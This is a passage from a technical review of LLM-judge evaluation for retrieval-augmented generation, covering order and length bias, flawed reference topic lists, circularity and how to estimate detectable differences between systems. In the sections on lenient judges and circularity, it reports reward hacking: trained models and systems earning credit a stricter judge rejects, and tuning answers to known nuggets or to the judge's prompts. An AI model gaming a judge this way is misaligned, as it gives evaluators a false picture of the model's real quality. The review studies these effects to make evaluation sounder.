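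However, much of that consistency came from ties. The judge declared a tie in both orders for 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both for only 9–29%. This is an improvement if the summaries really were equally good, but otherwise the judge has become more consistent by picking a winner less often. The judgment-distribution study by Wang and colleagues also found that judging without written reasoning reduced the most extreme position bias, so asking for reasoning doesn't always help.

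Length alignment changes the answers themselves. Zeng and colleagues had the system with the shorter answer rewrite it to within 10 words of the longer one's length. If several attempts failed, they had a model add text without changing the meaning. This worked for 85% of pairs, and they discarded the rest.

The judge then no longer sees the answers that users would get. To match the padded Eastmere answer, the concise one would have to grow from 46 words to about 118. The system might add useful points it had left out, padding or a false claim. Any of these could change the verdict, and the system would get no credit for answering briefly. Discarding pairs can also distort the result if the answers hardest to align differ from the rest.

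Giving every system the same length limit in advance treats them more evenly. Zarei and colleagues did this by counting the words in each summary and asking for revisions until it was close enough to the target. Only four of 800 summaries were still too far from the target after 100 attempts. A common limit works well when the final product has one, but it is less suitable for deciding which system gives better answers when each can choose its own length.

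Statistical length control leaves the answers alone and adjusts the win rate afterwards. *FairJudge* (2026) cites Length-Controlled AlpacaEval as an example of this approach. In a simple version, the evaluator fits a model such as

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *L*

where *P* is the probability that A wins and *L* is how many hundreds of tokens longer A's answer is. Setting *L* to 0 gives an estimate of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

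Suppose A's answers are always 100 tokens longer and win 62% of comparisons. The adjusted win rate is 55% if *b* is 0.3, but 47% if *b* is 0.6, which puts A behind. The evaluator cannot tell from these comparisons which value is right, because the length difference never varies. They need pairs with different length gaps, or an estimate of *b* from other systems.

Even with enough variation, the model can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its additional content. If A is longer because it covers the sale of the pool site, the adjustment removes some of the credit A deserves for including it. Length control brought rankings closer to human preferences in experiments by Xu and colleagues, but those experiments used general requests, on which models differed in style as well as quality. For research reports, where extra length often means extra coverage, it is safer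 to report both the raw and the adjusted win rates.

Self-preference is easier to avoid, because the evaluator can choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the answers, or combine judges from several families. If both systems use the same underlying model, as they often do in comparisons of RAG methods, one answer is unlikely to be more familiar to the judge than the other.

### Spotting an uncontrolled bias in a paper

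The methods section should state which system's answers came first. If they were always in the same position, the reported win rate includes the order effect. A 14-point effect, like the one between LightRAG's two modes, moves a single-order win rate 7 points from its balanced value. A reported win rate of 55% could then be 48% when balanced. With the 30-point effect from the self-comparison, a reported 65% could mean that the systems are equal. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) also warn in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* that judged comparisons of summaries from these systems can be highly sensitive to order, which is a reason for caution with much of the work on GraphRAG.

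Other problems leave signs in the results.

| What the paper reports | What may be wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Only an average over both orders | The judge may have contradicted itself on many pairs | Win rates for each order and the share of pairs that changed winner |
| No answer lengths, or much longer answers from the winner | Length may explain the lead | Results for pairs of similar length |
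| Wins on comprehensiveness but losses on directness | The system may simply write more | A check of whether the extra text adds relevant points |
| A judge from the same family as one system | Self-preference may favour that system | The same comparison with an unrelated judge |
| High agreement between repeated runs, but no order swap | The judge may repeat the same biased verdict | A sample judged in both orders |

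To control for order bias, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) judged every pair in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed. GPT-5.1 generated all the answers and also judged them, so any preference for its own text would not favour either side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assessed a sample of 50 queries to test how much the results depended on the judge.

If a paper has released its answers, a reader can check for biases in the judging with little work. Judging 50 pairs again in the opposite order will reveal a large position bias, and counting words will show whether the winning system writes longer answers. Comparing two runs of the same system is even more informative, because any large, consistent gap must come from the judging procedure or from chance differences between the runs.

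## How reference-based scoring goes wrong

A reference topic set can leave out correct points, contain errors, or consist mostly of points that every system covers. The judge can match topics too loosely or too strictly. Even with a good set and accurate matching, a topic score doesn't measure how well an answer reads or whether its other claims are true.

### Correct points missing from the reference

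Suppose a local company offered to pay for half the repairs to the Eastmere pool, but the reference set omits this. An answer that mentions the offer gains no recall and loses precision.

ASTRA-QA's scores cannot show how often this happens. When systems searched only the relevant documents, HiRAG, which retrieves from a hierarchy of summaries, had the highest precision at 77.3%. On average, about 23% of the topics in its answers matched nothing on the list. Some may be errors or padding, and others may be correct points that the peer reviewers never mentioned. An evaluator can find out by checking a sample of unmatched topics from the best answers against the source documents. If many are correct and relevant, the list is incomplete.

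A list can also include unnecessary requirements. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) distinguishes missing criteria from "misaligned or rigid" ones, which penalise good answers for omitting something the question didn't ask for. One example would be a topic that required the exact sale price of the pool site.

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which tests question answering over about 500,000 synthetic company documents, allows its references to be corrected. When a system retrieves a document that the reference doesn't include, three LLM judges decide whether it is required, valid but unnecessary, or irrelevant. If the set of required documents changes, the pipeline rewrites the reference answer and its list of facts. The public leaderboard scores every system against the same references and holds corrections until the next release, because scores based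 on different references would not be comparable.

There are cheaper remedies. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) has models from different families write the criteria, so that the list doesn't repeat one model's omissions. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) tells the judge in its prompt that lists of example answers are not exhaustive and that it may accept others. This gives credit to some correct answers missing from the list, but it also makes the score depend more on the judge's own knowledge.

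### Topics that every system covers

Suppose someone adds ten generic topics to the Eastmere list, such as "the pool was outdoors" and "the closure affected residents", and both answers cover all of them. The concise answer's recall rises from 6/10 to 16/20 and the padded answer's from 7/10 to 17/20, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. The padded answer still scores higher, but the judge now has ten more chances per answer to make a mistake.

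In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz and colleagues attribute bunched scores to generic nuggets combined with lenient judges. Their own nuggets are much more specific. For a report on the rising demand for avocados, one is how many litres of water each fruit takes to grow in Morocco, and another is how much suitable growing land Mexico could lose by 2050. Questions like these can separate strong systems, but a reader may not need the Moroccan figure, so a person should check that the list doesn't test trivia.

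The evaluator can find generic topics by calculating the share of systems that cover each one. A topic that every system covers may need rewording or removal, unless it is so important that a future system should lose credit for missing it.

### Loose and strict matching

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges gave credit wrongly. Several models checked answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions against lists of criteria, and the study compared their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. The table gives errors as a percentage of all verdicts.

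| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges were too lenient on balance. Leniency harms a ranking mainly when some systems gain more from it than others, and a system can learn to exploit a lenient judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to score well with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly checked the criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

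The researchers sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The Eastmere examples are invented.

| Error | Share | Eastmere example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The topic requires both the leak and the repair cost, and the answer mentions only the leak |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The judge infers from the closure that lifeguards lost their jobs |
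| Matching at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | The judge accepts "lessons suffered" for "enrolment fell by a third" |

The mix of errors was nearly the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Splitting compound topics removes the first type of error. The Step-DeepResearch prompt addresses the second by requiring the judge not to make assumptions about implied content and to support each verdict with examples from the report. Using full statements instead of bare terms reduces the risk of the third.

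*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, defines partial credit more tightly. A report gets 1 for covering the key facts and details of a criterion, and 0.5 for covering at least one substantive element but missing others. If its central claim contradicts the criterion, it gets 0. So an answer that says enrolment rose by a third, when the criterion says otherwise, gets no credit for mentioning enrolment.

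Judges can also be too strict. Pradeep and colleagues found GPT-4o stricter than NIST's assessors and concluded that such judges need calibration, whereas *Too Many Questions* describes LLM judges as more lenient than people. Whether a judge errs towards strictness or leniency evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the list, so no standard correction will work. An evaluator should have people label a sample of verdicts and count both kinds of error, separately for each system if possible.

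Both kinds of error appear in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of RAG systems that face conflicting information. Its first scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the correct name. One system learned to choose long answers listing several names, and its score fell from 48.9 to 19.2 under a stricter rule, while other methods' scores changed by only a few points. Another rule kept only the text before a separator. A Llama model often put its answer after the separator, so it scored 14.0 instead of 27.5. The study applied simple text rules to short answers, but its advice to compare answer lengths across methods is just as useful with an LLM judge.

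### Padding that raises recall

Adding text can raise recall but not lower it, so a system can increase its recall by listing everything that might be true. Suppose a third Eastmere answer lists 30 plausible consequences of closing a pool, and nine of them match the ten reference topics. Its recall is 0.90, compared with 0.60 and 0.70 for the other two answers. But its precision is only 0.30, so its F1 is 0.45, the lowest of the three.

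Longer answers can score higher even if the judge doesn't reward length itself. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade the answers against a rubric. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7. But after comparing the models that wrote the answers, Lin concluded that the judges weren't rewarding length itself. A rubric can still reward an answer for making more claims, and exam answers are shorter than research reports.

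In training experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, even when training used a stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers link these changes to longer answers with more claims, although their evidence is correlational. Judges without a reference often favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the original model more telling.

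Reporting precision alongside recall exposes this problem, and a length limit reduces it. TREC's 2026 RAG evaluation limited answers to 1,024 words, according to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026). A benchmark can also count coverage only if the answer passes a separate test. EnterpriseRAG-Bench sets an answer's completeness score to zero if it conflicts with the reference. The test matters because the most complete system isn't always the most accurate. An agent that searched the files with command-line tools covered 61.1% of the reference facts and answered 60.6% of questions correctly, while a simple keyword search covered 56.0% and got 68.8% right.

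*From Refuse to Richness* uses a stricter test that counts coverage only if the sources support every sentence. This is reasonable for a short answer, but a report of several hundred sentences would lose all credit for coverage over one unsupported remark.

### Coverage and unsupported content in ASTRA-QA

Wang and colleagues found that systems with better coverage usually also stated more of the unsupported topics on ASTRA-QA's lists. The table shows results for seven of the eleven systems, averaged over three settings that range from searching only the relevant documents to searching every document for that type of question.

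| System | Topic F1 | Answers with a listed unsupported topic |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| RAPTOR | 55.3% | 38.3% |
| ArchRAG | 49.9% | 38.2% |
| HiRAG | 49.9% | 32.1% |
| LightRAG, high mode | 49.5% | 26.0% |
| Plain RAG | 31.0% | 20.7% |
| KET-RAG | 24.5% | 8.5% |

HippoRAG has both the highest F1 and the highest share of answers with a listed unsupported topic. In 49 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven systems, the system with the higher F1 also has the higher unsupported share. One likely reason is that answers with more content have more room for both correct and incorrect claims. An evaluator who looked only at unsupported topics would choose KET-RAG, which covers little of what the questions ask for.

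The trade-off isn't fixed, though. LightRAG's high mode has almost the same F1 as ArchRAG but a much lower unsupported share. On questions about how news events changed over time, 63.2% of HippoRAG's answers stated a listed unsupported topic, and its F1 was only 15.1%. Plain RAG did better on both measures, with an unsupported share of 33.3% and an F1 of 23.8%.

The 38.7%, like ArchRAG's average on enumeration questions, seems to cover only questions with at least one unsupported topic on their list. Weighting HippoRAG's results for the five question types by the number of questions in each gives only about 20%.

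These percentages cover only topics that GPT-4o rejected while refining the references, so they aren't general error rates. A system with a low score has avoided a few anticipated mistakes but may have made many others, since the lists usually miss errors such as an invented date or a misread result. "Unsupported" also means only that the chosen evidence doesn't back the topic, which may still be true.

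A fuller check starts with the claims in the answer. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues describe a judge that splits a report into claims, compares each claim with every document the system retrieved, and keeps the best support score for each. This method still can't detect errors in the documents themselves.

Their results also show why coverage can't replace this check. A judge that used a five-item checklist produced a ranking of systems similar to the reference ranking by nugget coverage (tau of 0.67) but unrelated to the one by citation support (−0.05). A judge that checked only citations agreed more with the citation ranking (0.53) than with the nugget ranking (0.25). The reference rankings came mostly from another LLM judge, so these figures measure agreement with that judge more than with people.

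### Organisation and readability

Shuffling an answer's sentences barely changes its topic score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture organisation or style.

Dietz and Yang give an example in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*. Their system, Crucible, writes a list of nugget questions, finds passages that answer them, and joins the results into a report. The version that copied passages word for word scored highest of 16 entries in a report-writing competition, on a measure that combined nugget coverage with citation support. Dietz and Yang argue that sentence order doesn't affect readability because each sentence makes sense alone. A reader who wanted an explanation that builds from causes to consequences might disagree.

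An evaluator can test for this by having people read the highest-scoring answers, or by judging a sample head to head on organisation alone. TREC's 2026 RAG evaluation uses both nuggets and head-to-head comparisons. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, a participant's paper, notes that nugget scoring rewards factual density, while an assessor comparing two answers may also reward organisation and direct advice.

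### Errors in the reference itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge depends on the quality of its reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and writing and checking each pair took about an hour. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which supplies GPT-4 answers as references. They found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of these 40 references (37.5%) and corrected them.

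Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses without a clear majority verdict, then had five of the models judge the rest with different references. The table shows how well two of these models agreed with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, when judging one response at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
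|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer. Using its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help, but using a human-written one did. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, judged better than GPT-4o did without one. The same pattern appeared when judges chose between two responses. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer and 0.83 with a human-written reference.

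The reference's correctness matters most, regardless of who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with human-verified answers from GPT-4o. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, which is not a clear difference. A deliberately wrong reference lowered kappa to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct responses. Judges occasionally detected the error and disregarded the reference.

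Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least verify references written by models. They also warn that a judge favours its own responses more strongly when it uses its own answers as references, even if verifying those references improves its overall accuracy.

These references were complete solutions to questions with clear answers. One wrong topic in a list of 17 does less damage, since it changes recall by about 6 percentage points at most. But if some systems make the same mistake as the list, the error biases the comparison by raising their scores relative to those of accurate systems.

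In Lin's exam experiment, a good reference also mattered more than a powerful judge. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.88 with the full rubric, 0.89 with only the official answer, and 0.63 with neither. Expensive judges were no more reliable than cheap ones when both had the rubric. There were no human graders, so the only checks on whether the scores were right were tests with official and blank answers. The reliability figures show only how well the judges agreed with each other.

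GPT-4o-mini's many errors in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the cheap judges in Lin's study were much newer models. Most of the questions there also came with an official answer, whereas GPT-4o-mini had to interpret a list of criteria. A cheap judge can be good enough, but the evaluator should test it on the actual topic list first.

### Circularity

An evaluation is circular when it shares too much with the system it measures. In the simplest case, one model writes the reference and the answers, then grades the answers. If the model tends to make the false claim that an accident closed the Eastmere pool, the claim can appear in both the reference and the answer, and the judge will count it as a match. This shared mistake is enough to inflate the score, and self-preference can raise it further.

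Circularity can also arise when developers build a system around the nuggets that will score it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Crucible on 19 report requests from TREC. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets per request without help from a language model. An LLM judge then checked each report for those nuggets and for citation support.

When Crucible used the assessors' nuggets instead of its own, its nugget recall rose by 44–59%. When it also discarded sentences that failed the judge's own prompts, its scores for nugget recall, nugget density, relevance and citation support reached 0.97–0.99. The researchers do not consider these real gains. On the only topic they checked, they could not agree whether the report from this version or the one from the ordinary version had more relevant facts.

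Even without a leak, a system can guess some of the nuggets. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible and the assessors both wrote a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Such overlap should be more common when a language model drafts the reference nuggets, as in AutoNuggetizer.

Early results from TREC 2025 suggest the same. Filtering citations with the judge's prompt raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and Crucible's variants all scored 0.97–0.99. In another TREC task, human assessors scored variants of Crucible from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly, but the human scores separated methods that the automatic judge had scored nearly the same.

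Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if every system used the judge to reorder its results. They worked with rankings of retrieved passages, not long answers. UMBRELA, the LLM judge, originally agreed well with human assessors on the order of the top 60 systems (tau of about 0.85). After Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's labels to reorder every system's passages, tau fell to 0.63. Among the top five systems it was −0.40, meaning UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA but only 0.68–0.72 with the human assessors.

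Reordering the passages also improved the systems' scores from human assessors. Using a judge inside a system can therefore improve it, but the same judge can no longer measure the improvement. People had judged only 27 queries, so the result for the top five is uncertain, but the evidence of inflated scores is hard to dismiss.

Near-perfect scores and shrinking differences between systems are warning signs, especially if people don't see the same improvement. Having people write the nuggets keeps a model's mistakes out of the reference, but it doesn't protect a list that developers have seen, as the Crucible experiment showed with entirely human-written nuggets. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which organisers run the systems or judges without revealing the nuggets and prompts. Dietz and Yang add that organisers should keep people involved and use several independent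 measures.

ASTRA-QA avoids the simplest form of circularity because different models wrote the answers (Qwen3-8B), drafted the topic sets (GPT-4o) and did the judging (GPT-5.1). But the topic sets are public, so developers can tune their systems to them, deliberately or not. Developers who use these questions during development should report final results on new questions whose topic sets they haven't seen.

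## Repeatability and the smallest difference each protocol can detect

A result can change when the evaluator runs the judge again, switches to another judge or writes new questions. A gap between two systems means little unless it is larger than these changes. Adding questions reduces most of these changes, but it doesn't reduce disagreement between judges about which system is better.

### Where the variation comes from

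In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand splits the variation in scores by source. Suppose several judges score several systems' answers to the same questions. Some systems are better, some questions are harder and some judges are more lenient. The rest of the variation comes from combinations of these, and from chance:

- **System and question:** the concise system happens to know a lot about Eastmere.
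- **System and judge:** one judge likes the concise system's answers more than other judges do.
- **System, question and judge:** one judge overlooks a point in the concise system's Eastmere answer.
- **Run:** the same judge gives the same answer a different score the second time.

A hard question lowers both systems' scores and a lenient judge raises both, so these effects cancel when we subtract one system's average from the other's. The four effects in the list don't cancel. Let *Q*, *J*, *T* and *R* be their variances, in that order. With *q* questions, *j* judges and *r* runs, the error variance of a system's average score is

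error = *Q*/*q* + *J*/*j* + *T*/(*q* × *j*) + *R*/(*q* × *j* × *r*)

Two measures follow from this. If *S* is the variance between the systems' true averages, then

reliability = *S* / (*S* + error)

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

Reliability is the share of the variation in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them, and evaluators often aim for at least 0.8. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest observed gap between two systems' averages that counts as significant at the 95% level, allowing for error in both averages.

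### Why more questions stop helping

Every term in the error formula shrinks as *q* grows, except *J*/*j*. If one judge gives the concise system 0.2 points more than other judges would on a typical question, its average is 0.2 points too high on 30 questions and still 0.2 points too high on 1,000. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, only *J* is left:

reliability ceiling = *S* / (*S* + *J*)

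smallest possible detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × *J*)

The table applies the formulas to Anand's estimates for MT-Bench, with one run per answer and scores from 0 to 5.

| Questions | Judges | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.48 |

Adding a second judge to a 30-question test helps as much as adding 970 questions with the first judge, and takes 60 calls per system instead of 1,000. For a budget of 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, Anand calculates that the best design is 30 questions, four judges and one run. The results of the equal-budget study by Gao and colleagues favoured adding questions, but the study used one judge at a time, so it couldn't measure the benefit of a second judge.

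Whether *J* counts as error depends on the claim. If a team only wants to know which system GPT-5.1 rates higher, other judges' ratings are irrelevant, and testing on more questions will eventually give the answer. Most papers claim that one system is better, which implies that other reasonable judges would agree, so *J* counts as error for them.

### Ceilings under a generic rubric

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. The main experiment had 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Nine judges scored every answer three times on a generic scale from 0 to 5, without a topic set. The questions came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a set of questions that Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

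Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. The other six were current models, closer to what an evaluator would use today.

| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Current judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
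| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |

The last column assumes 30 questions and three runs. A single judge could reach a reliability of 0.8 on three of the four sets when the standard was the six current judges, but on none of them when it was all nine, however many questions the judge scored. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the paper lists the judges it covers. The six current judges came from only two companies, so they may agree more than a broader group would.

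The ceiling also depends on the systems being compared, because *S* is larger when the systems differ more. When Anand counted the 14 models as the systems instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt, MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a different reliability coefficient, KR-20, can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for correct ones, so the coefficient did not reflect the errors. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were.

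The minimum detectable difference doesn't contain *S*, so it avoids this problem. It is also easier to estimate. Anand's uncertainty about it was around 7%, compared with more than 100% for *S*.

### The ceiling for head-to-head judging

Anand also had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. The judges saw every pair in both orders, twice. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 questions.

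The reliability ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, which makes them easy to rank. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974, depending on which answer came first.

This is good evidence that judges agree more about which answer is better than about what score an answer deserves on a vague scale, but the size of the advantage is less clear. Anand notes that the lower ends of the intervals, 0.934 and 0.824, are above the ceilings for pointwise scoring, but that is true only of the nine-judge figures and of MT-Bench. With six current judges, the pointwise ceilings for Arena-Hard and the selected set were above 0.9.

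A judge with a high ceiling can also fail to separate similar systems. In this experiment *J* was 0.0011, so the smallest detectable difference with one judge is 1.96 × √0.0022, or 9.2 percentage points, even with unlimited questions. The ceiling is high because the systems' win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points and the same *J*, the ceiling would have been 0.69.

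On average, a system's win rate was also 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when it came second. The difference reached 25 points for one system, but some of that variation is probably chance because there were about 20 questions per order. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite effect with LightRAG's two modes, choosing the second answer more often.

### Is a 7-point gain detectable?

Suppose the old version of a system wins 40% of comparisons with a baseline and the new version wins 47%. The test has 500 questions, and one judge sees each pair in both orders. Anand's results imply that *J* is 0.0011 and that the other three variances add up to about 0.109. The calculation is then:

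error = 0.0011 + 0.109/500 = 0.00132

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.00132) = 0.101

The 7-point gain is below the 10.1-point threshold, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 17 points. The table shows what would change this conclusion.

| Design | Minimum detectable difference | Is a 7-point gain detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one judge | 10.1 points | No |
| 5,000 questions, one judge | 9.3 points | No |
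| 500 questions, two judges | 7.5 points | Not quite |
| 500 questions, three judges | About 6.4 points | Yes |

Resampling the questions, a common way to get a confidence interval, ignores *J*. In this example it would give a threshold of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.109/500), or 4.1 points. The gain would then look significant, but that conclusion would apply only to this judge.

The formula's threshold is also too low to plan a study around. If the true difference is exactly 10.1 points, the threshold with one judge, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 1.43 times the threshold, or 14.4 points with one judge.

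These figures come from a small experiment, so they are a rough guide to the size of the problem, not a standard for every evaluation. Anand checked 53 published win-rate gains against them. The median gain was 7.0 points, and 37 of the gains (70%) were smaller than the difference detectable with one judge, while 27 (51%) were smaller than the difference detectable with two. The papers used other questions, judges and baselines, so some of these gains may have been detectable, but authors should not assume that a gain of this size is.

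The comparison for pointwise scores is more direct because it uses the same benchmark. All 17 MT-Bench gains that Anand found in papers were smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with the benchmark's 80 questions. The median gain was 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale.

Readers often can't do this calculation. In Anand's audit of papers with judged comparisons, about 46% reported any uncertainty, 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled for order. A language model coded these papers, and on a sample of 30, a person who had not seen its answers agreed with it 88% of the time.

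### Verdicts that change between runs

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* seems to contradict the high ceiling for head-to-head judging. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 questions, comparing the same two answers 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The share was over 20% for eight questions per judge and 56% in one case.

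The same judges also scored each answer separately 50 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so the judges were picking winners between answers they rated almost equally.

The small gaps don't show that pointwise scores were more dependable, because they come from averages of 50 scores. Yagubyan estimates that a single score had a margin of error of ±1.2 points. One run of each protocol would have been unreliable on these pairs.

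The pairs were close by design, with both answers averaging over 9 out of 10. Some of the inconsistency may also come from position bias rather than chance, because the paper states that the order of the answers was randomised but also treats answer A as the one shown first. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

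Yagubyan's and Anand's results are mostly compatible, because Yagubyan measured verdicts on single pairs and Anand measured averages over many questions. Yagubyan calculates that 13.6 of 100 verdicts would change if a benchmark were repeated, and warns that this could reverse rankings. But some changes favour one system and some the other, so they partly cancel out in the win rate. At the study's flip rates, repeating the evaluation would typically move a win rate by about 3 points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 500. This variation is part of *R* in Anand's model, which shrinks as questions are added.

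Brocai and Becker give an extreme example of unreliable verdicts that still produce a reasonable ranking. They had Gemma-3-4B compare school reading passages in both orders, and it chose the same passage both times in only 22% of pairs. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 78%. Yet the two models' rankings matched a ranking by teachers about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was more consistent on pairs the teachers placed far apart, and those pairs largely determine the ranking.

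That helps little when a team is comparing two versions of one system. The two versions' answers may be close on nearly every question, and errors on close pairs would then affect the comparison itself.

The two studies also recommend different uses of the budget. Yagubyan found that a majority vote took 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and recommends at least 10. Anand found one run best at every budget examined. Repeated runs make sense when the verdict on a particular pair matters, such as when deciding which of two reports to send to a client. It is usually better to use the calls for other questions and judges when comparing systems.

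Repeated runs won't remove disagreement between judges. In Yagubyan's study, two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions after 50 votes each. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

Anyone who repeats a judgment should check that the service isn't returning a stored response. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated calls returned stored responses, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

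### Scores with a fixed reference

Anand's generic rubric uses an overall score from 0 to 5, so the ceilings of 0.600 to 0.929 don't apply to topic-set scoring. Anand also rescored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own prompt, its 1–10 scale, and its reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, which gives a hint of what a reference might do. On the same systems, questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

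The experiment changed the prompt, scale and references together, so the references may account for only part of the improvement. The minimum detectable difference improved much less than reliability did, from 0.61 to 0.56 on a 0–5 scale. The new protocol mainly spread the systems' scores further apart, which raises reliability.

None of Anand's main experiments used a topic set. In a small pilot for selecting questions, a checklist separated five systems only about a quarter as well as the generic rubric, and Anand dropped it. The paper doesn't describe the checklist, so the result is weak evidence about carefully built topic sets, but it suggests that a checklist doesn't automatically separate systems better.

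Lin found much closer agreement when judges had a rubric with point values. Across six inexpensive judges and 24 exam questions, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores. Differences in judges' leniency accounted for 0.2%, and disagreements about particular answers for 4.3%. Reliability was 0.92, and 73% of repeated gradings were identical.

The 0.92 isn't comparable with Anand's ceilings. Lin measured how well judges agree on individual answers, including answers to different questions. If every system does badly on a hard question, Lin's coefficient rises, but the effect cancels out when Anand compares systems. Lin's coefficient also depends on how varied the answers are, as Zhu's does. On six questions with no published rubric, it was only 0.47 because judges gave all the answers similar scores. They disagreed by about as much as they did on questions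 with detailed rubrics.

Lin's results are harder to interpret for long answers. The six systems' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, with or without a detailed rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and without human graders Lin could not determine which. The strong agreement comes mainly from questions whose answers a judge can check against a key.

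Anand, Yagubyan and Lin therefore agree that judges differ most when the answers are close and the prompt leaves them a lot of discretion. Comparing two answers or using an official answer removes some of that discretion. None of the three tested a topic set on long reports, so their results don't show which protocol detects smaller differences between such reports.

### Repeatability of topic lists

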